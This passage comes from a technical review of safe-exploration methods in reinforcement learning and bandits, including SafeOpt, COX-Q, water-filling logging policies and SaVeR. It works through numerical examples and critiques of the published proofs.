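Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for such a policy, staying within the limit as it does so, and then uses it as the baseline. Let *d* be the starting margin and *ρ* the widest margin that any policy has. Over *T* episodes, the regret grows as

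√*T* / *ρ* + 1 / (*dρ*),

apart from factors such as the length of the episode. For S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi prove a bound that grows as √*T* / *d*. With *d* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 5, the factor on √*T* falls from 10 to 0.2, in return for a one-off term of 2. They also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors.

S-OPS has the same weakness as EpsMix, because it draws one of the two policies and follows it for the whole episode. In the example, one episode in twenty runs a policy whose cost may reach 12, although the limit is 10. This is acceptable for a budget of fuel or money, where costs average out over episodes, but not for an exposure limit that has to protect a particular patient.

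### Being able to get home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addresses irreversible damage by defining safety as the ability to return to the starting state. If someone stops the exploration at an unpredictable moment, there must be a policy that brings the system back with at least a chosen probability. For a helicopter learning to fly, this means it can still land.

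Banning dangerous states and actions is not enough, because the danger can depend on how often the policy uses them. Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a patch of sand. It has a 99% chance of making one crossing safely, but only a 37% chance of making 100. Marking the sand as safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of these two plans, so the constraint has to apply to the whole policy.

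Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A stricter requirement, used in its place, can be checked quickly. It rules out some safe policies, and in one grid example it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

In one experiment, a simulated rover explored a height map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The measure of learning was how much the uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

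| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A weak constraint produced the most data because a stuck rover collects nothing more. In the shop, by contrast, caution always made the estimate worse. These figures come from one map, and a 30% chance of losing a real rover would hardly be acceptable. The method also needs a prior belief about the terrain and sensors that can examine a slope from a distance.

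### Testing only what is already known to be safe

SafeOpt, introduced by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), requires the expected result of every trial to meet a threshold, and good results from earlier trials cannot make up for a worse one. One of the paper's applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting may hurt the patient. SafeOpt treats the choice of each setting as a one-step decision.

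SafeOpt starts with at least one setting known to be safe and a limit on how steeply the result can change between similar settings. Suppose the comfort score must stay at least 5, the current setting scores at least 7, and the score can change by at most 2 points per volt. Every setting within 1 volt is then safe to try. If a trial at the edge of that range shows a score of at least 6.5, settings up to 0.75 volts further out are also safe. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the safe range, SafeOpt chooses the one whose score is most uncertain.

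With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and finds nearly the best one it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. If comfort falls to an unsafe 4 between 3 and 4 volts and rises to 9 at 7 volts, SafeOpt will not cross the unsafe range to reach 7 volts. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the approach to decisions over several steps, but it requires that each action have one certain outcome and that the agent always have a safe way back to states it knows are safe.

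The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The theory requires a numerical bound on how complicated the unknown function is, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that people can rarely derive one from what they know about a real system. The original confidence intervals can also be so wide that they prevent exploration. Every existing implementation the researchers knew of used rules of thumb instead, which invalidated the theoretical guarantee. Their algorithm, LoSBO, does not need the complexity bound for safety, but it still needs the limit on steepness. In the stimulation example, if the score could actually fall by 4 points per volt, a setting that the algorithm classified as safe might score 3.

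### COX-Q

The methods with safety proofs mostly handle small problems or depend on assumptions that a robot with cameras and dozens of joints does not meet. For such robots, engineers use neural networks and usually have to measure safety instead of proving it. Many of these systems learn *off-policy*, which means they reuse old data and explore with a behaviour policy that differs from the one they are improving. This reduces the amount of new data they need, but a limit on the improved policy does not automatically apply to the behaviour policy.

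*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents ORAC, which shifts each action towards higher predicted reward and lower predicted cost. ORAC does not enforce the cost limit during data collection. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, March 2026) introduces COX-Q, which adds a control for this.

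COX-Q changes both the direction and the size of the behaviour policy's shift. While the predicted cost is within the limit, the policy moves towards higher reward. Above the limit, it moves only in directions that should not reduce the reward or increase the cost. The size of the shift depends on how far the predicted cost is below the limit. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and each unit of movement adds 4, the shift can be at most half a unit. If the cost is already too high and the shift would raise it, the policy does not shift. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recent costs have exceeded the limit.

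COX-Q depends on its cost predictions, so it trains several networks to predict the whole range of possible costs. In some tasks it discards the lowest predictions to avoid underestimating the danger. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that the predictions can be unreliable and the control ineffective early in training, when there are few data.

COX-Q was tested on three sets of simulated tasks. In the first, four kinds of robot had to move while exceeding a speed limit on no more than 5 of every 1,000 steps. Over ten random seeds, COX-Q kept speeding during data collection near or below that rate, especially in the middle and later stages, while each rival exceeded it on at least one task. In the second, robots had to reach targets among obstacles. Because collisions were infrequent, the networks underestimated the risk at first, and the robots exceeded the collision limit. The new exploration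 rule also made little difference there, since seeking reward rarely conflicted with avoiding collisions.

The driving tests covered overtaking on a highway and turning at two kinds of junction without traffic lights. The table counts how often the car collided or left the road during 512,000 training steps (leaving out the first 5,120), and then in 2,000 test drives per scenario with the finished policy. The ORAC version used the same kind of prediction networks as COX-Q, so the comparison isolates the exploration rule.

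| Method | Training: overtaking | Training: intersection | Training: T-junction | Crashes in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 | 918 | 0 |
| SACLag | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 | 138 | 5 |

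COX-Q had between a third and a half as many accidents as ORAC during training, and its final policy rarely got stuck waiting. But CAL, which deliberately overestimates costs and does not explore optimistically, had fewer training accidents than COX-Q in all three scenarios. COX-Q had about 16% more training accidents than CAL, though its final policy was safer. Training takes so long that each method was run only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

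The driving results are also weak evidence of whether COX-Q can keep to a limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan set the limit close to zero so that the car's cost would always exceed it and the rule for conflicting directions would apply often. They also switched off the adjustment based on recent costs, which would otherwise have stopped the exploration. With a cost of 10 per accident, the limit of 0.01 per drive would allow about 6 accidents in 6,000 test drives, but the finished COX-Q policies had 138.

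## Safe logging policies for one-step decisions, 2021 to 2022

Learning algorithms such as Conservative UCB and COX-Q are designed to earn reward, and the data they produce are a by-product. A firm that wants to evaluate policies later needs a logging policy that makes those evaluations as accurate as possible while keeping the loss of reward within a set limit.

Two papers design safe logging policies for one-step decisions. In *Safe Optimal Design with Applications in Policy Learning*, another version of their work on safe data collection, Zhu and Kveton (2021) consider a firm that does not yet know which policies it will evaluate. In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) consider how to compare a known target policy with the baseline. Both methods fix the logging policy before collection starts and, like conservative bandits, limit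 the loss of expected reward to a set tolerance.

### A floor under every action

The limit depends on the actions' expected rewards, which the firm does not know before it collects the data. Zhu and Kveton first assume only that each expected reward lies between 0 and 1, and require the limit to hold for every combination of expected rewards in that range.

This requirement turns into a simple rule. Suppose the tolerance is 20% and the baseline policy takes some action 60% of the time. It is possible that this action always earns 1 and all the others earn nothing. The baseline would then earn 0.6, and the logging policy would earn exactly the probability with which it takes that action, so this probability must be at least 80% of 0.6, or 0.48. The same argument applies to every other action in turn. The logging policy must therefore give each action at least

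(1 − tolerance) × its baseline probability.

These floors are also sufficient. If every action keeps at least 80% of its baseline probability, the total reward is at least 80% of the baseline's for any nonnegative rewards.

The floors add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the firm to distribute as it likes. The best distribution depends on what the data are for.

### Filling from the bottom

For a firm that may later want to evaluate any policy, Zhu and Kveton make the logging policy's smallest action probability as large as possible. One divided by this probability is the largest importance weight that any target policy can produce. Without a safety limit, the smallest probability is largest when the logging policy chooses evenly among the actions. Douglas and colleagues later proved that an even choice also minimises the worst-case error when the designer knows neither the target policy nor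 the rewards.

With the limit, Zhu and Kveton use *water-filling*. This method starts with every action at its floor and gives the spare probability to the least likely action until it is as likely as the next one. It then raises both together, including each further action once they reach its level, until no spare probability is left.

In their example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the tolerance is 20%. The floors are therefore 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Raising the first action's probability to match the second's uses 0.16. Splitting the remaining 0.04 equally between those two actions gives final probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48.

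The usual mixture on websites, here 80% baseline and 20% random choice, gives (0.147, 0.307, 0.547). This is safer than the limit requires because the random choice sometimes picks the baseline's most likely action too. The firm can reduce the baseline's share to 55%, at which point the third action reaches its floor and the mixture is (0.205, 0.315, 0.48).

| Logging policy | Probabilities | Share of baseline reward kept in the worst case | Visitors needed for 100 records of the rarest action |
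|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 80% baseline, 20% random | 0.147, 0.307, 0.547 | 91% | 682 |
| 55% baseline, 45% random | 0.205, 0.315, 0.48 | 80% | 488 |
| Water-filling | 0.26, 0.26, 0.48 | 80% | 385 |
| Even choice | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 56% | 300 |

The tightest mixture gives the second action a probability of 0.315, which is more than its floor of 0.24 requires. Moving some of the excess to the first action raises the minimum without breaking the limit. No such improvement is possible after water-filling. The actions that received no extra probability are at their floors, so their probabilities can't be reduced. The others are already level, so raising one of them would lower another.

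Zhu and Kveton show that the tightest mixture is optimal if the baseline's probabilities take at most two different values, or if the tolerance is so large that choosing evenly among the actions is safe (44% or more in the example). Otherwise, some action has a baseline probability between the highest and the lowest, and the mixture gives that action more probability than necessary. The shop meets the first condition because its baseline always shows free delivery. With a 10% tolerance, both methods therefore show the coupon to 10% of visitors.

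Water-filling also improves the guaranteed accuracy of later evaluations. With water-filling, if rewards are between 0 and 1, the importance-weighted estimate for any single target policy from 10,000 visitors is within 0.052 of the policy's true value with 95% probability. The bound is 0.066 for the tightest mixture and 0.093 for the usual one. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the bound allows for a target policy that always takes the rarest action. Zhu and Kveton prove a similar bound that covers all policies at once, so a firm that picks the policy with the highest estimate loses at most twice that bound compared with the best policy.

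### Comparing two policies

A firm that already has a target policy in mind can use the tolerance more selectively. Wan and colleagues focus on how much better or worse the target policy is than the baseline, which usually decides whether the firm launches it.

Let *d*(*a*) be the target policy's probability of action *a* minus the baseline's. The difference in value is the sum of *d*(*a*) times the action's expected reward. To estimate it, the analyst multiplies each observed reward by *d*(*a*) / *b*(*a*), where *b* is the logging policy, and takes the average. The variance follows as it did for a single policy, with *d* in place of the target probability. One visitor contributes

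Σ *d*(*a*)² × (*μ*(*a*)² + *σ*(*a*)²) / *b*(*a*) − (the true difference)²,

where *μ*(*a*) and *σ*(*a*)² are again the mean and variance of the action's reward. The last term does not depend on the logging policy. The means and variances do matter, but they are unknown, so Wan and colleagues replace them with an upper bound that is the same for every action. What remains to be minimised is

Σ *d*(*a*)² / *b*(*a*).

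This sum is a proxy for the variance. Without a safety limit, it is smallest when each action's probability is proportional to the absolute value of *d*(*a*). An action that both policies take equally often gets zero probability, because its reward cancels out of the comparison.

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a baseline of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and a target policy of (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The target differs from the baseline by −0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the best unconstrained policy splits the traffic evenly between the first two actions. The sum is 0.09 / 0.5 + 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.36. But if only the third action gave any reward, this policy would receive none, while the baseline would receive half the maximum.

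With a tolerance of 20%, the floors are 0.32, 0.08 and 0.40. The third action contributes nothing to the comparison, so it stays at its floor of 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for the other two. An even split would give each 0.30, which is below the first action's floor, so the first gets 0.32 and the second 0.28. The sum is 0.09 / 0.32 + 0.09 / 0.28 = 0.60.

| Logging policy | Probabilities | Stand-in for the variance | Share of baseline reward kept in the worst case |
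|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a limit | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.36 | 0% |
| Even choice | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.54 | 67% |
| Best within the 20% tolerance | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% |
| A/B test, half on each policy | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.72 | 63% |
| 80% baseline, 20% target | 0.34, 0.16, 0.50 | 0.83 | 85% |
| Target policy only | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.13 | 25% |

The usual mixture of baseline and target needs about 37% more visitors than the safe optimum for the same accuracy. It sends half its traffic to the third action and uses only 15 points of the 20-point tolerance. Wan and colleagues also relate the variance to the chance of detecting a real improvement. If a test with the mixture would detect the target policy's advantage 80% of the time, the safe optimum would detect it about 90% of the time with the same number of visitors. The A/B test is less accurate and less safe than the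 safe optimum.

Water-filling gives the same policy here, so the example shows an advantage over mixing but not over the earlier paper. The two designs differ when the tolerance is larger. At 50%, water-filling gives all three actions equal probability, with a sum of 0.54. The design for comparison keeps the third action at its minimum probability of 0.25 and gives each of the others 0.375, which reduces the sum to 0.48.

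The stand-in is inefficient when rewards differ widely between actions. Suppose there is no safety limit, and the first action produces a sale 1% of the time and the second 30%. A designer who knew this would show the second action to about 85% of visitors. The even split needs about 60% more visitors for the same accuracy. Wan and colleagues prove that no logging policy is best for every set of rewards, and that theirs has the smallest worst-case variance. Theirs is also best on average if the designer has no reason to expect higher or noisier rewards from one action than from another.

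To evaluate the target policy alone, the designer replaces the differences with the target policy's probabilities and keeps the same floors. Without a limit, running the target policy then minimizes the stand-in. Better designs, such as those based on Neyman's rule, require some knowledge of the rewards.

Wan and colleagues added the combination of designing data collection for a specific evaluation and limiting the reward lost during data collection. They call their paper the first on collecting data for efficient policy evaluation, with or without safety constraints, but this claim is too broad because gradient search for a behaviour policy dates from 2017.

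### How earlier data relax the limit

The floors protect the firm against extreme possibilities that it can often rule out. If earlier data show that a new action earns a reasonable amount, the firm can take that action more often and take the baseline's most common action less often than the floor requires.

Both papers express earlier knowledge as a region that contains the true expected rewards with high probability, for example a confidence interval for each action. The limit then has to hold only for rewards inside the region. With intervals, the worst case is easy to find because each action's reward is at the lower end of its interval if the action's probability is above its floor, and at the upper end if it is below.

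Suppose a shop estimates from about 22,000 old records that between 19% and 21% of visitors buy when offered free delivery. With a 10% tolerance and no data on the coupon, the lower end of the coupon's estimated purchase rate is zero, so the shop still cannot show the coupon to more than 10% of visitors. More records of free delivery would not change this limit.

A few records of the coupon do. If its lower end is *L*, the largest safe share is

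0.021 / (0.21 − *L*),

where 0.021 is the tolerance times the upper end for free delivery. Wan and colleagues suggest a standard interval that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If the coupon sells to 30% of those who see it, 55 coupon viewers raise *L* to 0.10 and the largest safe share to 19%. After 100 viewers the share is 36%, and after about 180 the limit no longer binds. At the initial 10%, the shop gets its first 55 coupon viewers from 550 visitors, so a short cautious round can pay for a much more informative second one.

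With several actions, the region contains infinitely many combinations of rewards, so a computer cannot check each one. For intervals, Zhu and Kveton convert the problem into a linear program. For other shapes, both papers use a *cutting-plane* method. It first finds the most informative policy while ignoring the limit, then finds the rewards in the region under which that policy does worst. It adds a constraint that the policy must meet the limit under those rewards, and solves again. It repeats this until the policy meets the limit for every combination in the region.

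In the design by Wan and colleagues, earlier data change the limit but not the objective. Each old record keeps the weight of the policy that collected it, so its contribution to the variance is already fixed. Tucker and Joachims use mixed weights, which make the objective depend on the old log too. Wan and colleagues recommend mixed weights when the old policy never took some of the relevant actions, as in the shop.

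A relaxed limit can fail if the region used to set it misses the true sales rate. Suppose the shop ran its 100-viewer trial in a holiday week, but in a normal week only 5% of those who see the coupon buy. Showing it to 36% of visitors then yields 0.64 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.146 sales per visitor, which is 27% below the baseline instead of the permitted 10%. The original floor would have kept sales at 0.185. Even with a representative trial, a 95% region misses the true rate in up to one case in twenty, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

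Without earlier data, a policy that responds to the visitor must meet the floors separately for each kind of visitor, because it is possible that only one kind ever buys anything. For example, it must earn at least 90% of what the baseline would have earned from new customers, and the same for returning customers. With earlier data, both papers relax this requirement and let a surplus from one group offset a shortfall in another. This permits more exploration, but the average can again hide a severe loss for a small group.

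### Many actions described by a few features

Water-filling becomes useless for large catalogues. With 10,000 items, even an unconstrained policy shows at least one item no more than once in 10,000 visits, so some importance weights may reach 10,000. Both papers therefore add a version in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of an item's features, such as its length or genre, with the same feature weights for all items. A record of one item can then help estimate the reward of similar ones.

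Zhu and Kveton choose the logging policy to minimize the uncertainty of the most uncertain item. Without a safety limit, this worst-case uncertainty depends on the number of features but not on the number of items. Earlier data provide a region of plausible values for the unknown weights, usually an ellipsoid around the best estimate.

Their smallest example has two actions, each with its own feature, so the weights are the two rewards. The baseline takes the actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the tolerance is 10%, and earlier data show that the rewards are within about 0.3 of 1 and 2. The second action's floor would be 0.72, but the design lowers it to 0.67 because the first action is certain to earn some reward. The first action therefore gets 33% of the traffic, compared with 28% under the floors and 23% under the usual mixture of the baseline and random choice. If the estimated rewards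 are 2 and 1 instead, the baseline mostly takes the worse action, and an even split is safe.

Wan and colleagues need to know only the weights of the features on which the two policies differ. If both policies recommend equally long programmes and differ only in how much comedy they show, the effect of length cancels. They estimate the weights by least squares from the combined old and new data. Old records therefore affect the objective as well as the limit in this version, and the design allocates less traffic to features that the log already covers well.

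The gain depends on the assumption that rewards are a weighted sum. If comedy works well in the evening and badly in the morning, but the features do not include the time of day, the estimate for a policy that shows comedy only in the evening will be too low, however much data the firm collects. Importance weighting does not require this assumption, so Wan and colleagues use it to compare policies built on different models.

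### Tests on simulated and real data

Zhu and Kveton tested the feature-based design on random problems with 100 actions and a tolerance of 10%, using 50 problems for each comparison. They compared it with the best unconstrained design and with the usual mixture of the baseline and random choice. The unconstrained design gave the most precise estimates but broke the limit. The safe design and the mixture always stayed within the limit, and the safe design was the more precise of the two. It was nearly as precise as the unconstrained design when the tolerance was large or there were many features.

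A second test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The actions were 100 images, and only images of one chosen digit earned a reward. The safe design was again almost as precise as the unconstrained one, which Zhu and Kveton take as a sign that safety may reduce precision only slightly on real data.

Two features of these tests favour the safe design. They compared it with the plain mixture, and the tightest version would have been harder to beat. They also used random baselines. With 100 actions, a baseline drawn this way gives its most likely action only about 5% of the traffic on average. A production policy that nearly always shows the same item leaves far less room below the limit.

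Wan and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of each of three problems and varied the tolerance.

| Problem | Actions | New records | Old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| Choice that depends on one of 30 kinds of visitor | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| Choice among items with 5 features | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The target policy was built to be better than the baseline in about half the simulations and worse in the rest. The proposed design was compared with five others: a mixture of baseline and target, the Zhu–Kveton design, an even choice among all actions, an A/B test that split traffic equally between the two policies, and the proposed design without its safety limit. The simulations measured the error of the estimated difference between the policies, the chance of detecting a real improvement, and how far expected reward fell below the minimum.

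Their design had negligible losses below the minimum. It had lower error than the other two safe methods, the mixture and the Zhu–Kveton design, and detected more of the real improvements. The A/B test and the even choice were slightly more accurate than their design when the tolerance was very low, but they had a considerable risk of breaking the limit. The version without a limit was more accurate than both.

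A low tolerance has this effect because it keeps the safe policy close to the baseline, which rarely takes the second action in the three-action example. At 5%, the safe optimum is (0.38, 0.145, 0.475) and the stand-in for its variance is 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the A/B test. Above a tolerance of about 10%, the safe optimum is more accurate than the A/B test. The A/B test doesn't change with the tolerance, so it is more accurate at low tolerances because it ignores the limit.

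The simple simulation suits the method unusually well. The assumption that the average squared reward is equal across actions was almost exactly true, because every action's reward had a standard deviation of 3 and a mean between 0 and 1, which put the average squared reward between 9 and 10. The starting guess about each action's reward was also centred on the true value. If the 100 old records were spread evenly over the ten actions, this guess had about 96% of the weight in the final estimates. The simulation shows that the limit holds when the region is in the right place, but it doesn't test what happens when the region is misplaced.

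The tests on digit images avoided the first of these problems, because a correct label earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. In one test, each of 100 images was a different situation, the ten actions were the possible labels, and the two policies were classifiers of different types, each trained on 1,000 examples. The methods ranked largely as they had in the simulations. In the feature-based problems, enforcing safety again reduced accuracy by almost nothing, since records of safe actions also provide information about risky ones.

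### Updating the design a few times

A single fixed policy cannot use what the firm learns during data collection, so Zhu and Kveton also propose SafePE, an algorithm that recomputes the safe design in phases. In each phase, it halves the target error, uses the intervals from the previous phase to relax the limit, and drops actions that are clearly worse than the best. Once all remaining actions are certain to meet the minimum, it stops using the baseline.

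SafePE's regret is of the same order as Conservative UCB's, apart from logarithmic factors, but it needs far fewer changes. For a million visitors, it needs at most about 21 phases, whereas Conservative UCB may change its choice with every visitor. Within a phase, SafePE shows each action in one continuous block, starting with the baseline so that the limit holds at every moment. These blocks are convenient for the firm's systems, but as with the pooled stages of a rollout, a difference between days can be mistaken for a difference between actions.

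### Too strict for rewards and much stricter for costs

Requiring safety under every possible reward is very cautious. The coupon sells better than free delivery, so showing it to more visitors would raise sales from the first day. But without data, the shop must show it to at most 10% of visitors in case it sells nothing. Wan and colleagues point out that this caution has a practical advantage. The floors apply to each kind of visitor separately, so the shop does not need to know beforehand who will come and can compute the probabilities when a new kind of visitor arrives.

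The floors are not strict enough when an action's reward can be negative. Suppose each coupon viewer costs the shop as much as one sale earns. Showing the coupon to 10% of visitors then yields 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08 per visitor, less than half the minimum of 0.18. The proof assumes that no reward is negative, so a firm with negative rewards must first shift or rescale them, but shifting changes what a percentage of the total means.

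A worst-case limit on a separate cost sets a ceiling on each action's probability instead of a floor. Suppose the shop requires that unsubscribes exceed the baseline's by no more than 10%, whatever the unsubscribe rate of each offer. Perhaps everybody who sees the coupon unsubscribes and nobody who sees free delivery does. The baseline, which never shows the coupon, would then lose no subscribers, and showing the coupon to even one visitor in a thousand would break the limit. The ceiling is 110% of the action's baseline probability, so it is zero for an action that the baseline never takes. Such an action can't be tested until someone has evidence about its cost, whereas a worst-case limit on lost reward only slows the testing of new actions.

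## A cost-value constraint for multi-step problems, 2024

The shop could never test its coupon under a worst-case limit on a separate cost. SaVeR (Safe Variance Reduction), which Mukherjee and colleagues presented in 2024, makes such tests possible. A firm that runs its baseline for a while does better than the limit requires, and SaVeR uses the surplus to try actions that nobody has tested.

Conservative bandits also build up a surplus, but they are designed to earn reward, and their limit applies to that reward. SaVeR is designed to estimate the target policy's value accurately, and its limit applies to a separate signal. It also covers multi-step problems, unlike the safe logging policies of 2021 and 2022. Mukherjee and colleagues believe they were the first to study this combination.

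### The limit after every episode

The firm collects *K* episodes of up to *L* steps, which gives *n* = *K* × *L* observations. It can choose a new behaviour policy before each episode. The problem is to

minimise the average of (*Y* − *V*)²

subject to *C*(*b*₁) + … + *C*(*b*ₖ) ≥ (1 − *α*) × *k* × *C*₀ for every *k* from 1 to *K*.

*V* is the target policy's value and *Y* is the estimate of it, so the first line is the mean squared error. *C*(*b*₁) is the cost-value of the behaviour policy in the first episode, *C*₀ is the baseline's cost-value, and *α* is the tolerance. The limit applies after every episode, so whenever the firm stops, it should have stayed within the limit up to then.

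A higher cost-value is better, despite the word "cost", and this affects how strict a percentage tolerance is. Suppose the shop records a 1 for each visitor who stays on the mailing list, which gives the baseline a cost-value of 0.99 and the coupon 0.94. A 10% tolerance sets the minimum at 0.891, so the shop could show everyone the coupon. If it instead counted unsubscribes and allowed 10% more than under the baseline, it could show the coupon to only 2% of visitors. To get the same protection while counting visitors who stay, the shop would have to set the tolerance at about 0.1%.

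### What the firm must already know

SaVeR requires the probability of every transition between states and the baseline's cost-value, which a firm might know from long use of the baseline. It learns the rewards and the other policies' cost-values as it runs. The sets of states and actions must be finite, and the baseline must always take the same action in a given state, as the shop's does.

Every episode starts afresh, so returning to the baseline always yields a cost-value of *C*₀. This avoids the problem of customers who have learned to wait for coupons, but only if the episodes are separate. If one month's coupons change what people do the next month, the baseline's cost-value changes too, and SaVeR's running total will be wrong.

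To form the estimate, SaVeR averages the rewards recorded for each action in each state, then works backwards from the last step using the target policy's probabilities, treating the averages as exact. The estimate uses no importance weights.

The proofs rely on assumptions that the algorithm doesn't need. They require normally distributed rewards and cost signals, with averages between zero and a fixed maximum. They also require a tree-shaped problem, a large number of observations and a "tractability condition", which is meant to exclude problems where the limit leaves too little room for informative actions.

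### Explore, measure or return to the baseline

The safety budget is the total cost-value so far minus the minimum required so far. SaVeR checks it before each episode and picks one of three policies.

| Safety budget | Episode | Policy that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Any | Baseline |
| Zero or more | Up to the square root of *K* | Exploration |
| Zero or more | Later | Sampling for accuracy |

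Mukherjee and colleagues include exploration because sampling for accuracy concentrates on actions with noisy rewards and may leave the cost of the others poorly measured. They allow any exploration policy that measures the cost of every action the target policy might take. In a test of 10,000 episodes, exploration stops after the first 100.

Sampling for accuracy works as it does in ReVar and ignores the cost signal. The limit determines when the informative policy runs, but not how that policy chooses actions.

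### Spending more than the budget holds

Suppose the baseline's cost-value is 0.5 and the tolerance is 10%. The minimum is then 0.45 per episode, so each baseline episode adds 0.05 to the budget, and ten of them add 0.5. An episode worth 0 then reduces the budget to 0.05. Because that is not negative, the rule allows another such episode, which takes the budget to −0.4. Eight more baseline episodes are needed to bring it back to zero. The total is therefore below the minimum after every episode from the twelfth to the nineteenth, although the limit is supposed to hold throughout.

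This happens because SaVeR checks only the budget left by earlier episodes. Conservative UCB calculates what the budget would be after the trial, so it would not have allowed the second bad episode.

SaVeR does have another safeguard. It subtracts a confidence margin from the estimated cost-value of each episode. In a one-step problem with *A* actions, the margin is

√(ln(*A* × *n* × (*n* + 1)) / *T*),

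where *T* is the number of times SaVeR has taken the action. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the margin is 4.4 after one trial and 0.44 after a hundred. In the example, the first bad episode would take the calculated budget from 0.5 to about −4.4, and SaVeR would run the baseline almost 90 times before it tried anything else. The margin would therefore prevent this overdraft, though at a high price.

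(As printed, the formula subtracts a margin for baseline episodes too. Here that would keep the calculated budget negative for all 10,000 rounds after a single trial. The baseline's cost-value is known, so those episodes need no margin.)

The margin cannot protect the first episode. The budget starts at zero, and the rule allows exploration at zero, so SaVeR explores immediately. If that episode is worth 0, the total stays below the minimum until the tenth episode. In later episodes, the true budget is usually higher than the calculated one because the calculation has already subtracted margins, and the difference can offset a bad episode. But the margins are meant to cover errors in the estimates, and errors as large as the margins would eliminate that difference.

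SaVeR would close the gap if it required a budget of at least 0.45 before running anything other than the baseline, because even an episode worth 0 could not then push the total below the minimum. The change would add about nine baseline episodes at the start of the test.

### An informative action that the limit rules out

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in some problems no safe method can come close to the accuracy of an unconstrained one. Their example is a one-step choice between three actions, where the target policy takes each action a third of the time.

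| Action | Cost-value (higher is better) | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline action | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Better action | 0.5 + tolerance | 0.001 |
| Unsafe action | 0 | 0.25 |

Almost all the uncertainty about the target policy's value comes from the unsafe action. Neyman's rule allocates rounds to each action in proportion to its standard deviation. The standard deviations here are 0.032, 0.032 and 0.5, so the unsafe action gets 0.5 / 0.563 = 89% of the rounds.

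With a 10% tolerance, the average cost-value must be at least 0.45. If the better action, worth 0.6, fills all the other rounds, the unsafe action's share *x* must satisfy 0.6 × (1 − *x*) ≥ 0.45, so it can be at most 25%. The estimate also requires a few rounds of the baseline action, which lowers the best safe share to 24%.

| Behaviour policy | Baseline action | Better action | Unsafe action | Cost-value | Variance per round |
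|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.37 | 0.084 |
| Most accurate | 6% | 6% | 89% | 0.06 | 0.035 |
| Most accurate within the limit | 4% | 72% | 24% | 0.45 | 0.117 |
| SaVeR's rule in the long run | 89% | 1% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.292 |

Dividing the last column by the number of rounds, *n*, gives the mean squared error. The best safe policy therefore needs 3.3 times as many rounds as the most accurate one to reach the same error, and more data will not change this ratio. The gap between their errors is 0.082 / *n*. Without a limit, the gap between a good algorithm's error and the ideal shrinks much faster, roughly as 1/*n*^1.5.

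Mukherjee and colleagues' term for such problems, "intractable", is too strong for this example, because the firm can still estimate the value as precisely as it likes if it runs enough safe rounds. After 10,000 safe rounds, the typical error is 0.0034, compared with 0.0019 for the most accurate policy.

The published proof uses a tolerance of 25%. It mistakenly sets the ideal shares in proportion to the variances instead of the standard deviations, which gives the unsafe action 99% instead of the correct 89%. Its safe plan also takes the unsafe action in 37.5% of the rounds, although the limit allows up to 50%. The conclusion still holds, because even 50% is well below 89%.

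The last row of the table shows SaVeR with known variances and without the exploration or the confidence margins. SaVeR needs about 2.5 times as many rounds as the best policy within the same limit, because it rebuilds its budget only with the baseline, which adds 0.05 per round. The better action would add 0.15, but SaVeR hardly uses it because that action's reward has little noise and the accuracy rule doesn't include its cost-value.

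### A condition with the inequality reversed

The tractability condition should exclude problems like this one. A simple version follows from the averages. Suppose a good estimate requires the informative policy in a share *c* of the episodes, the rest run the baseline, and the informative policy's cost-value is lower than the baseline's by a share *g*. The average shortfall is *c* × *g*, so the plan is safe if

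*c* × *g* ≤ *α*.

In the three-action example, *c* is 0.89 and *g* is 1, so the condition fails at a 10% tolerance. In the shop's mailing-list example, *g* is 0.05, so the condition holds for any *c*.

Mukherjee and colleagues begin with the same argument. They take the worst possible policy for *g*, and they require it to run in at least *c* × (*n* − √*n*) of *n* rounds. But the condition they arrive at is

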